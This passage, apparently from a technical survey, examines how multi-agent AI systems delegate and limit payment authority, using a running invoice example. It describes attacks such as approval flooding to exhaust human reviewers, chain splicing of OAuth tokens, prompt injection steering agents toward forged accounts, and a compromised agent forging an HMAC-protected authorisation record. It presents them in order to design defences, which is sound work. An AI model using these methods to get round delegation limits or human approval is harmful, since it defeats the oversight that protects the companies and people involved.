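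A parent agent can also weaken a check without answering any question. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a parent running in one of three more permissive modes overrides a sub-agent's permission setting. Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents, so a permissive setting at the top could affect agents that a developer meant to restrict.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends never treating output from further up the chain as proof of authorisation, and checking authority again at each privileged action. AESP enforces a strict version of this, in which its signing component accepts a review decision only if the human owner's key has signed it, so no agent can approve another's request. This closes the route through P but sends every review to one person.

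A company could also let parent agents refuse requests and supply facts but not approve anything. P could tell B which invoice a transfer belongs to, or stop the transfer. For small payments, the approver could be a separate agent that hasn't read the invoices and sees only the call and the register entry. That agent could still be wrong, but the invoice's author would have less influence over its decision.

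### How carefully people approve

Sending requests to people helps only if they read them. In Anthropic's figures from August, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post. Most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

The stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, who rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting its automatic judge as the alternative, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. These points may explain the low overall rate, but they don't explain the decline as easily. The decline looks like habituation, though testers who click quickly may also have been more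 likely to reach 50 prompts.

In this study, the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the judge missed. A person who approves everything can do harm if the company relaxes other checks because "a human reviews it". Willison agrees that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour.

A compromised agent can also exploit an approver's fatigue by sending request after request. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this in seven systems, none of which limited such floods within a run. Their own gateway did limit them, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, although the approver was simulated.

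Asking people is also useful because they may know things no agent has been told, such as that a supplier went bankrupt last week, and because they can be held responsible. They also seem to pay more attention to some questions than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some of those rejections were surely about taste, not safety, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

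Some users also replace step-by-step approval with looser supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same Anthropic study but reports that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Either way, interrupting is a poor safeguard for payments because they are over before anyone can react.

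The evidence favours asking for approval rarely, and about decisions that matter. The company could have finance approve each new supplier and account number once, and let fixed rules handle later transfers to that account. Finance would then get a few requests a month that are important enough to check by phone, instead of dozens a day that look alike.

### Testing when to ask by replaying completed runs

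A company can estimate how often its agents will need to refer decisions to a person by testing oversight policies on recorded work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this, developed at Scale AI, and applies it to 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each of 16 agent systems answered every question and stated its confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand.

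The reliability of the combined system is

R = c · a + (1 − c) · h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A policy qualified only if the lower end of the confidence range for R reached the target, which was 76%.

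GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases to qualify, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives about 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856.

The reviewer accuracy (h) of 0.9 is an assumption, since no clinician reviewed the cases. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if reviewers were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need about 81%. The main calculation also assumes that h stays the same however many cases reviewers receive. If reviewers tire, as Anthropic's testers apparently did, their accuracy falls as they review more cases, and sending them more could make the system less reliable.

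Replaying a recorded run is valid only if the oversight decision doesn't change the run. The medical audits meet this condition because the agent finishes before anyone decides whether to review its answer, so Chatrath and colleagues can try many thresholds on the same recordings.

If finance refuses P's payment, P might ask for other bank details, return the task to O or try a smaller amount. A recording of a run in which the payment went through shows none of this. The company can use old recordings to count how many runs would have triggered at least one approval request under a new rule. To find out what happens after the first answer, it has to run the agents again under that rule, with real or simulated approvers.

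## Narrowing authority each time an agent delegates

If O gives P its own login, P can do everything O can. Under the rule of attenuation, O can pass on less authority than it holds, but never more. Surapani and colleagues observe that agent systems often don't explicitly narrow authority, so an agent that only has to summarise documents may inherit the right to change them. They describe narrowing at each delegation as a design intuition that a few early sources share, not a settled consensus.

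### Combining two scopes

In the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), Muruaga defines a scope as four sets:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R contains the permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, such as "internal" or "confidential", and X the combinations of actions that must not occur in one session. To combine two scopes, the software intersects the permissions and unites the prohibitions:

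S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each time an agent delegates, APC combines the delegator's scope with the receiving agent's role scope, which is the most the company lets that agent do. The combined scope includes a permission only if both scopes contain it, but includes a prohibition if either does. Software outside the model calculates the combined scope and signs it.

Agent P may inherit a ban on combining "edit register" with "pay" even though P can't edit the register, because such bans apply to every agent in the session.

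Combining scopes gives the same result in any order, and combining a scope with itself changes nothing. A company can therefore add a restriction without working out where it belongs in the sequence, which it couldn't do with the redaction and fraud rules.

### Budgets and depth limits

The four sets specify what an agent may do but not how often or how much. APC therefore adds a delegation budget with six limits: the number of hops, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across different domains, and the amount of computing. The software sets these limits when the session starts, and they can only decrease along the chain. None of them limits a sum of money, so the invoice run needs a seventh that does. Tallam's architecture can accommodate one, because each permission consists of a resource, an operation, constraints on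 the action's arguments, and an expiry time.

A depth limit restricts how many times in a row authority can be delegated. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that stores the number of remaining hops in every grant. A new grant must have a lower number than its parent, and an agent whose number is zero can act but can't delegate. The limit doesn't cap the number of agents at each level, so O could still delegate to a hundred agents directly.

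Designs count hops differently. In *Overlaying Governance*, the parameter K is the number of onward delegations allowed, so K = 0 forbids them. The user's grant to O is itself the first hop, so a limit of three hops from the user corresponds to K = 2 on that grant. If a company enters 3 by mistake, B can delegate too.

### The invoice run, hop by hop

Suppose the company allows three hops and nobody has paid anything yet.

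| | User to O | O to P | P to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions requested | read, pay | pay | pay, change payee |
| Actions obtained | read, pay | pay | pay |
| Resources | invoices, supplier register, payment account | payment account | payment account |
| Spending limit | 5,000 euros | 3,000 euros | 3,000 euros |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 18:00 | 18:00 |
| Hops remaining | 2 | 1 | 0 |

P receives only "pay", up to 3,000 euros. It can no longer read the supplier register, so the check on its transfers has to make the comparison with the register. B also asks for "change payee", which would let it redirect a payment. B's role may well include that action, but P's scope doesn't, so intersecting the two removes it. B can make the transfer but can't delegate it to another agent.

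DelegateGuard and Tallam's architecture would instead reject B's entire grant because it contains a permission that P lacks. P would then have to delegate again without "change payee". Rejection delays the payment but makes the excessive request hard to overlook. If the company uses intersection, it should at least log the permissions it removed and tell B about them. Otherwise, B may plan to use a permission it doesn't have.

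These limits don't stop P from paying the forged account, since that payment is also a "pay" action on the payment account, but they cap the loss at 3,000 euros instead of the account's whole balance. B runs at another company and uses its own bank credential, so the limits restrain B only if its software or the bank receives proof of them and enforces them.

### Why an agent's reach never grows along the chain

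Muruaga proves a theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, about how much a compromised agent could damage. Each resource r has a score blast(r) from 0 to 1, which depends on how many people or systems the damage would affect, how hard it would be to undo, and how sensitive the data are. Each agent pᵢ has a limit on its total score and a record of how much of that limit is used up. Its blast radius is the set of resources it can still reach:

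BR(pᵢ) = { r in R(pᵢ) : blast(r) ≤ limit(pᵢ) − used(pᵢ) }

The theorem states that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁) at every hop, meaning that an agent can't reach any resource that its delegator can't. The proof has five steps:

1. The agent's resources are an intersection with its delegator's resources, so they contain nothing new.
2. The agent's limit is at most its delegator's limit.
3. The agent's record of use starts at its delegator's figure and can only rise.
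4. By steps 2 and 3, the agent has no more left to use than its delegator has.
5. Any resource the agent can reach therefore belongs to the delegator's resources and has a score that the delegator can still afford. The same argument applies at the next hop, and so on down the chain.

The theorem fails without step 3, the accounting condition. Suppose O has already spent 2,500 of its 5,000 euros when it gives P a limit of 3,000. If P's record starts at zero, P can spend 3,000 euros, although O has only 2,500 left. If P's record starts with the 2,500 that O has spent, P can spend only 500.

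That is safe but stricter than necessary. The company could instead give P the smaller of 3,000 euros and O's remaining 2,500, which also keeps P from having more left to spend than O. Under either method, P's limit must change when O makes further payments, and parallel sub-agents need a shared total.

The theorem allows the blast radius to stay the same at every hop, but Muruaga's default setting lowers the limit by 30% each time. That default fits the invoice run badly because the last agent takes the irreversible step. If the session starts with a limit of 1, O gets 0.7, P gets 0.49 and B gets 0.343. Muruaga's example score for sending an external email is 0.78, so even O couldn't send one. For B to use a resource with that score, the session would have to start at about 2.3.

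The blast radius also counts only what an agent can do directly. R can only read the mailbox, so its blast radius is small. But if a forged invoice misleads R, R's list can cause P to pay the wrong account. Muruaga calls the theorem a containment guarantee, which is true of R's own actions but not of what other agents do with its results.

To test the implementation, Muruaga wrote 99 scenarios with chains of 2 to 8 hops, including attempts to widen a scope, exhaust a budget and act beyond the depth limit. APC correctly allowed the action in 23 scenarios and refused it in the other 76. These results are good evidence that the code follows the design in the cases Muruaga thought of. Nobody has yet checked the proof by machine.

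### Authority as the intersection along the chain

Tallam's version of the delegation chain is the composite principal. It lists every party from the user to the acting agent, with the permissions each held when it delegated, the time of the delegation and its duration. The acting agent's authority is the intersection of all these sets:

K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

The engine removes expired permissions from each set before calculating the intersection. If each set starts as a subset of the one before, the intersection equals the last set at first, but calculating it also catches errors in timing. Suppose O receives a two-hour permission at 16:00 and gives P the same permission for two hours at 17:00. P's permission has no longer a duration than O's, as Tallam's rule requires, but it would run until 19:00. When O's permission expires at 18:00, it drops out of the intersection, so P loses it too.

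Tallam tested a reference implementation on 5,000 random chains of up to six delegations. It calculated the correct intersection every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a permission that the parent lacked. This mostly confirms that the code handles sets correctly. Decisions took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average for chains of 1 to 16 principals, and 99% took less than 20 microseconds. These times exclude delays in the agents and the enforcing systems, which the test only modelled.

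Tallam argues that the architecture's invariants hold, including that no action can exceed K\*, but doesn't formally prove them. Tallam describes the random trials as property-based testing and leaves formal verification to future work.

### A person's permission and the agent's own session

*Overlaying Governance*, a design from Huawei, doesn't calculate a new set of permissions at each hop. It adds agents to a graph that records which people may use which resources, and it allows an agent to use a resource under three conditions:

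- A person who may use the resource stands at the start of a delegation chain that leads to the agent.
- Every link in that chain is currently valid.
- The agent itself has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to, such as a department or project.

In the paper's example, a developer named Alice delegates to a planning agent, which assigns one agent to read documents and another to change code. If a document contains an injected instruction to publish the code, the reading agent can't carry it out because it has no delegation for the code repository. However, a delegation link in the published schema doesn't specify an action, so someone has to add a limit such as "read only" as a condition on the link.

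The depth parameter K is optional, and the core model leaves it out. To enforce it, the company creates a separate "may act for" relation for each permitted level, which is practical when K is small.

*Overlaying Governance* proves that the model never authorises an agent unless all three conditions hold. Its speed tests used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relationships. The median check stayed under 7 milliseconds and took at most 1.32 times as long as without agents. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long, because a few checks in large graphs were slow. The delegation chains went at most two hops past the first agent, so the tests don't show how the design performs with long chains.

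| | APC | Tallam | *Overlaying Governance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the acting agent | its delegator's scope and its own role | the permissions of everyone in the chain | a person's permission, a valid chain and the agent's session |
| Must agents in between hold the permission? | yes | yes | no |
| Support for the main claim | written proof and 99 scenarios | informal argument and random trials | written proof |

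### Deciding which scope is narrower

Software can enforce attenuation only if it can tell whether one scope lies within another. *Overlaying Governance* points out that this comparison requires an ordering of scopes, and that the right ordering depends on the domain. Sets of tool names are easy to order, because {pay} is a subset of {read, pay}. Amounts and deadlines have a numerical order, and a folder lies within its parent folder.

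A company may regard "schedule payment" as a milder form of "pay", since someone can still cancel a scheduled payment. But a comparison of tool names treats the two as unrelated, so P couldn't delegate "schedule payment" unless someone had recorded the relationship.

Task descriptions have no obvious ordering. "Make sure the supplier gets its money" could justify changing the supplier's bank details, even though it may seem narrower than "settle this invoice". A language model could compare the two, but it would sometimes be wrong.

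DelegateGuard offers a partial solution by writing purposes as paths. For example, "settle_invoices/pay" lies within "settle_invoices" because it begins with the same text. The comparison is fast and deterministic, but it checks only the labels, so "settle_invoices/update_bank_details" would also pass. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore derive the labels from the structure of the workflow and separately check the operation, the data and the destination.

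### Roles that leave little to narrow

Suppose the company gives all its finance agents one role that includes every finance action. The intersection then returns the delegator's scope unchanged, and P can do everything O can. All the conditions of Muruaga's theorem still hold. DelegateGuard requires each new grant to be smaller in at least one respect, but the lower hop count alone satisfies this requirement.

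Tomašev and colleagues would require a delegating agent to pass on only the resources that the subtask needs. Somebody must decide which resources those are. O's model has the most information about the subtask, but it may request more than necessary as a precaution. Zhou and Zhang note that the choice of scope may still depend on a model even where cryptography prevents later agents from expanding that scope. A company can instead write a fixed template for each common task, but a template that is too narrow blocks legitimate work.

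DelegateGuard's results show that a well-chosen scope can help block attacks and reduce data leaks. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested it on five office workflows, each with only one legitimate destination for the data. In 45 runs with injected instructions, one language model proposed the attacker's action 42 times and another 44 times, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In a separate study of 90 longer runs, the monitor reduced the leakage rate from 84.4% to 20% without preventing any task from being completed. But these tests started with a suitable grant, and DelegateGuard doesn't correct one that is too broad.

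Some leaks remain possible even with a narrow scope. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. For example, P has to send B a payment reference and could put a confidential price in that field.

### Specialists with more authority than their caller

Strict intersection also blocks some useful work. In Hardy's story, the user had no right to write to the billing file, so limiting the compiler to the user's authority would have protected that file. But the user presumably had no right to write the usage statistics either, and the compiler needed that right to do its job.

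Agents can be in the same position. Suppose the company adds a fraud checker, F, which compares suppliers' account numbers with employees', because dishonest staff sometimes invent suppliers and pay themselves. F must read the payroll, but neither the user nor O may. Under the strict rule, F can't read it when acting on their behalf.

The company could satisfy the rule by giving the user and O access to payroll, but that would defeat the rule's purpose. O would need every permission that any agent below it might use, and O also receives text that came from strangers' invoices.

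Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asks whether a delegation from A to B carries "A's authority, B's authority, or neither". The question arises even without an attacker. Tallam's later architecture uses the intersection of A's and B's authority, which is safe but leaves F unable to work.

*Overlaying Governance* is more permissive because the agents between the person and the acting agent don't need the permission. If the user could read the payroll, F could do so even though O can't. This user can't, but the head of personnel could delegate payroll access to F directly. However, the authorisation theorem requires only that some permitted person is at the start of a chain to F, not that this person requested the current task, so F might read the payroll for anyone who can send it a message.

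F would then be a confused deputy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers language models especially prone to this failure because their training generally doesn't teach them to question a user's authority. The company would therefore have to tie each of F's sessions to the person who requested the work.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate "meta-permissions" that control which permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent that holds a permission may not be fit to pass it on. Conversely, a company could use meta-permissions to let O assign payroll checks to F without letting O read the payroll. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an outside verifier approve a transfer when the delegating agent can't judge the recipient.

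A custodian, a mechanism from Zhou and Zhang's survey, seems to fit F best. It holds the credentials, validates the caller's grant, and carries out only the operation that the grant allows. The user and O would have permission to ask whether an account belongs to an employee, and F would look up the answer using its own access to the payroll. Strict intersection then works because everyone in the chain has permission to ask. This approach works less well for open-ended tasks, such as assessing a legal dispute from confidential files, where nobody can list the permitted questions in advance.

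The answers can also reveal which accounts belong to employees if O submits one account number after another. F should therefore limit how many questions O can ask and accept only account numbers from invoices awaiting payment. It could also report matches to the company's fraud team and tell O only that the payment is on hold.

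## Proving a delegation chain to a system that did not see it

P asks B, which another company runs, to transfer 1,900 euros to a supplier. B's software was not involved when the user gave O the task or when O passed the payments to P. It receives only P's request, and a stranger could send one that looks the same.

B therefore has to establish which program is acting, what authority it holds, who delegated that authority and through whom, and which person it ultimately acts for. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out these questions for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. B must also check that P is the rightful holder of the credential it presents. B cannot rely on a signed request alone, because the signature proves that P sent the request but not that P may order payments. A copy of the user's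 grant proves that someone may order payments, but P could have stolen it.

Both kinds of proof use cryptographic keys. With a digital signature, the signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, so B can check signatures but can't produce them. HMAC needs less computation but uses the same secret key to create and check proofs, so anyone who can check a message can also forge one.

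### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. An authorization server issues the program a token, which is a short record of what the program may do. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specifies how a program can trade one token for another when it passes work on. For P's request to B, the exchange could work like this:

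1. P receives a token from O along with the task.
2. P sends this token to the company's authorization server, with proof of its own identity.
3. The server signs a new token that is addressed to B and names P as the sender.
4. P presents the new token to B with its request.

The three hops would then produce these tokens, simplified and with invented values:

```
user to O
{ "iss": "company", "sub": "user", "aud": "O",
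  "authorization_details": { "actions": ["read", "pay"],
      "total_eur": 5000, "payees": "registered", "hops_left": 2 },
  "exp": "18:00", "cnf": "key of the user's device" }

O to P
{ "iss": "company", "sub": "user", "aud": "P",
  "act": { "sub": "O" },
  "authorization_details": { "actions": ["pay"],
      "total_eur": 3000, "payees": "registered", "hops_left": 1 },
  "exp": "18:00", "cnf": "O's key" }

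P to B
{ "iss": "company", "sub": "user", "aud": "B",
  "act": { "sub": "P", "act": { "sub": "O" } },
  "authorization_details": { "actions": ["pay"],
      "total_eur": 3000, "payees": "registered", "hops_left": 0 },
  "exp": "18:00", "cnf": "P's key" }
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `sub` is the person the agents act for, and `aud` is the intended recipient. The `act` field names the current sender, with earlier senders nested inside it, and `cnf` identifies the current sender's key. The limits are in `authorization_details`, which comes from a separate OAuth extension.

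When the third token arrives, B should check that:

- the signature matches the company's public key,
- the token is addressed to B and hasn't expired,
- P signed the request with the key in `cnf`,
- B hasn't already acted on the same request,
- the transfer is within the limits.

B can't complete the last check because it doesn't have the supplier register. If B's software ignores limits it can't evaluate, it won't enforce the rule about registered suppliers. B should refuse such a token, or the company should replace "registered" with the supplier's account number before the token leaves the company.

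### What the nested names don't prove

Recipients may use the current sender in an access decision, but the specification treats the earlier names as "informational only". *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two further gaps. The list contains the agents' names but not the limits at each hop, so B can't tell whether O had a 3,000-euro limit to pass on. The authorization server also writes the list without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent.

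*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes "chain splicing", an attack disclosed in February that a compromised agent can use to exploit the second gap. The exchange takes two tokens, one for the person and one for the acting agent, and an attacker can submit tokens from different tasks. Suppose P still has a token from an earlier job that identifies agent X. P submits it with the user's token from the invoice run, and the server signs a new token that names X as acting for the user, although nobody in this run delegated anything to X.

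Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for every hop. Each receipt identifies both agents, both tokens and the narrowed permissions, so a verifier can follow the receipts back to the user's consent. The company's server signs the receipts, so B still has to trust it.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Token Exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hop. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. The issuer starts with a secret key K and an identifier. Each restriction, called a caveat, goes into the calculation of the next code:

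s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "total at most 5,000 euros")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "total at most 3,000 euros")

O holds s₁ and gives P the identifier, both caveats and s₂. P can add a caveat by calculating s₃ from s₂. To remove the 3,000 euro caveat, P would need s₁, which it can't feasibly work out from s₂. The verifier uses K to recalculate the sequence and then checks the request against every caveat. Adding "total at most 10,000 euros" would therefore not raise P's limit, since the 3,000 euro limit would still apply.

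The drawback, as *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) notes, is that every verifier needs K. If B's company has K, it can check the user's grant but can also write a new one. Biscuit, a later design, avoids this with public-key signatures. Its restrictions are rules in Datalog, which FORGE also uses for policies.

Biscuit has its own data format, however, and Asor proposes getting the same effect with formats that OAuth systems already use. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that an agent use its key to sign a narrower token for the next agent's key.

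Narrowing permissions without a server is quick and still works when the server is down, but the company may not learn that P has brought B in. Sweeney's design instead involves the server at each hop, so it can check that the new permissions are narrower and revoke them later.

### Tying a token to its sender

An ordinary token works for anyone who has it. If an attacker copies P's token from a log file, B can't tell the attacker from P. A sender-bound token works only if the sender proves that it has a particular private key. The sender can do this by signing a proof for each web request, using the OAuth extension DPoP, or when it opens the encrypted connection, using the OAuth extension for mutual TLS.

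P also needs a way to obtain its key. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, uses a service that checks a process's properties before issuing it a short-lived identity document. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that such a check "authenticates the container and not the content". P would therefore still pass the check after a prompt injection.

The binding also covers only one hop. McGuinness proposes in *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens* that the recipient enforce only the current sender's key, though earlier agents' keys may stay in the nested entries as history.

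None of these mechanisms is enough alone. Dantuluri and Sundi compared them with their eight requirements, three of which are most relevant to B:

| Mechanism | Traces authority to a person | Narrows it at each hop | Ties the token to its sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | yes | partly | no |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | yes | yes | partly |
| SPIFFE | partly | no | yes |
| DPoP and mutual TLS | no | no | yes |

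These are their readings of the specifications, not test results. The first "yes" for Token Exchange seems generous, since chain splicing can produce a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened.

### A broker that combines the mechanisms

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program of about 160 lines of Python that issues tokens and checks every tool call. When an agent delegates, the broker creates a short-lived token that contains only the subtask's permissions and works only with the receiving agent's identity. Only that agent can delegate it further. Before each tool call, the broker checks the token's code, expiry, sender and restrictions without consulting a model.

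The broker was compared with a setup in which every agent shared one broad token. The synthetic environment had 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. In each of 2,000 random delegation scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with the shared token could reach all 8,100. With the broker, it could reach exactly the actions in its subtask, an average of 1.5.

The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 depends mostly on how large Dantuluri and Sundi made the environment and how small they made the subtasks. They acknowledge this and instead emphasise that a sub-agent's reach stays the same as a company adds more tools. This result follows from the design, and the test confirms that the code implements it.

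The broker also withstood 11 attacks on the tokens themselves, such as removing a restriction or delegating someone else's token, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A check took about 2.6 microseconds and an exchange took 5.4.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- The broker, the identity service and every enforcement point work correctly.
- An attacker can't break the cryptography.
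- The system correctly identifies the program behind each request.

When Dantuluri and Sundi tested without the third assumption, letting the attacker present the victim's identity document, the stolen token worked. They haven't yet connected the broker to an agent framework or tested it with a live model.

According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the broker also blocks a confused deputy, but it can do so only when the harmful action is outside the token's permissions. It would not stop a payment to the forged account, which the token permits. Only the broker holds the secret needed to verify its tokens, so B's company would have to either ask the broker about each token or receive the secret, which would also let it forge tokens.

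### What MCP, A2A and the IETF drafts cover

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) ties each access token to one server. That protects only one hop, from an agent to a tool.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, the revision also clarifies that an agent asking for more permissions should keep the ones it has already requested. This suits long tasks, but it lets an agent's authority grow during a run.

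Servers may not follow the specification. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the survey of live tool servers mentioned earlier also found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 OAuth-enabled servers it tested.

A2A lets agents publish signed descriptions of themselves, but Otsuka and colleagues found that it leaves decisions about identity and authorization to other protocols. When P passes a request on to B, it also sends it as a new request, so B would see P as the caller and would need an extension or a separate token to learn about O and the user.

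In June, the IETF group responsible for OAuth took on agents acting for users, and several dozen individual drafts now cover parts of the problem, according to Sweeney. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months. A more advanced document, on identity chaining, was approved for publication this year. It describes how to exchange a token from one organisation for one that another accepts. This preserves the user's identity between organisations but doesn't limit what each agent may do.

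Reece concluded in August that no widely deployed mechanism lets a recipient independently verify a narrowing delegation chain that comes from another organisation and is tied to a particular person, while also supporting withdrawal and a common audit trail. Rampalli (2026) has begun comparing pairs of proposals with Reece's requirements in *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation*, which suggests that a solution may have to combine several proposals.

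### A test with four parties over A2A

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a delegation chain using invented medical claims. A client sends a reimbursement request to a patient's agent, which passes it to a hospital's agent, which passes it to an insurer's agent. The insurer has to decide on the claim without having seen the first two steps.

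They added three layers of protection to A2A, one at a time:

| Protection | What it adds | Median processing time | Data per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A alone | nothing | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| plus sender's context | the current caller signs its identity and the claim's details | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| plus authorization record | the original limits, the path and an expiry time | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
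| plus signed request | a new signature over each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The times exclude the network. Even so, 5 milliseconds is short compared with a call to a language model.

Donno and colleagues then tried 15 manipulations, and the system rejected 14. It detected a false sender, altered text, and changes to the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action. It also rejected an extra agent in the path, a different destination, an expired record, and the reuse of an old request or authorization. The researchers repeated five manipulations 100 times each with the same result, but the checks are deterministic, so the repetition provides little evidence about other attacks.

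The one that succeeded added the permission `approve_reimbursement` to what the patient's agent had passed to the hospital. The verifier checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but it never compared one agent's permissions with the next agent's. In symbols, a valid path does not imply

Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ

In the invoice run, this would be like accepting "user, O, P, B" as a correct chain without noticing that B had gained the right to change payees. Donno and colleagues tested this check in isolation. In the full system, an outsider couldn't have exploited this weakness, because changing the record requires a key.

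A separate experiment gave a malicious hospital agent that key. The prototype protected the authorization record with HMAC, and every component that created or checked the record shared one secret. The attack went as follows:

1. The hospital's agent received an authorization for at most 120 euros.
2. It changed the amount to 9,000 euros and recalculated the fingerprint of the authorization.
3. It added its own genuine entry to the delegation path.
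4. It recalculated the protective code with the shared key.
5. It signed a new request to the insurer with its own private key.

The insurer's agent accepted the claim because every check passed. The code proved only that someone with the key had written the record.

A macaroon would have stopped this attack, since agents in the middle of the chain don't receive the root key. But an insurer that held that key to check grants could still forge one. Donno and colleagues also suggest keeping the originator's signature throughout the chain, which would prevent both forgeries.

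### A valid chain and a justified payment

Suppose the company fixes all this. B receives a token with genuine signatures, every scope is narrower than the last, and P proves that it holds the right key. P then asks B to pay the account in the forged invoice. The payment is wrong even though the chain is valid. The chain shows that the user authorised O to pay suppliers and that O passed that power to P, but not that this account belongs to a supplier.

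Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, connect the two questions by checking where a call's arguments came from before issuing a token for it. For P's transfer, the policy engine would require that:

- AgentCap hasn't isolated P after earlier suspicious behaviour,
- the payment tool is in its catalogue,
- the recipient has support from a trusted source,
- the purpose that P declares is on the tool's list,
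- P's trust score is high enough,
- P has already obtained any permissions that must come first, such as checking the balance,
- the new permission doesn't complete a forbidden combination.

The third check stops the forged payment. Like FORGE's provenance policy, it accepts the account number only if the number also appears in a source the policy marks as trusted, such as the supplier register.

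The resulting token covers one action on one resource. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. P could pass it to another agent only in the same session and under these conditions, where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry and d the remaining depth:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Before the call runs, a gateway verifies each signature back to the policy engine and compares each token's limits with those of the previous token. The A2A prototype lacked this comparison.

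Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran two models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with and without AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Loss of tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | 73.6% to 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | 75.7% to 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% to 8.6% | 74.1% to 62.2% | 11.7 points |
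| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% to 0% | 73.0% to 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o needed only a misleading text answer, which never reaches the gateway. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks with AgentCap and 68.0% with Progent. The difference partly reflects who wrote the policies. A model generated Progent's policies during the run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's by hand, using the tools and task descriptions, and finalized them before testing. A company that knows less about its agents' tasks in advance should expect more wrong refusals. Each figure comes from a single run.

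Evidence about delegation is much thinner than evidence about injected instructions. In small, controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

AgentCap also depends on one company's records and gateway, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run systems to future work. B could verify the token's signature, but it would have to trust the company's claim that the account number came from the register.

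### Evidence after the act

Everything so far concerns whether B should make the payment. If the payment goes to a thief, the two companies will want to know who sent what. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes two kinds of record for that purpose.

The first is a receipt for each output. When R's host releases the invoice list, it signs a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a character. Because the host signs instead of the model, an injected instruction can't make R sign something false about its own output. The receipt would later show that R's host released a list with the forged account number, but Liu and Yu say it wouldn't have prevented the release.

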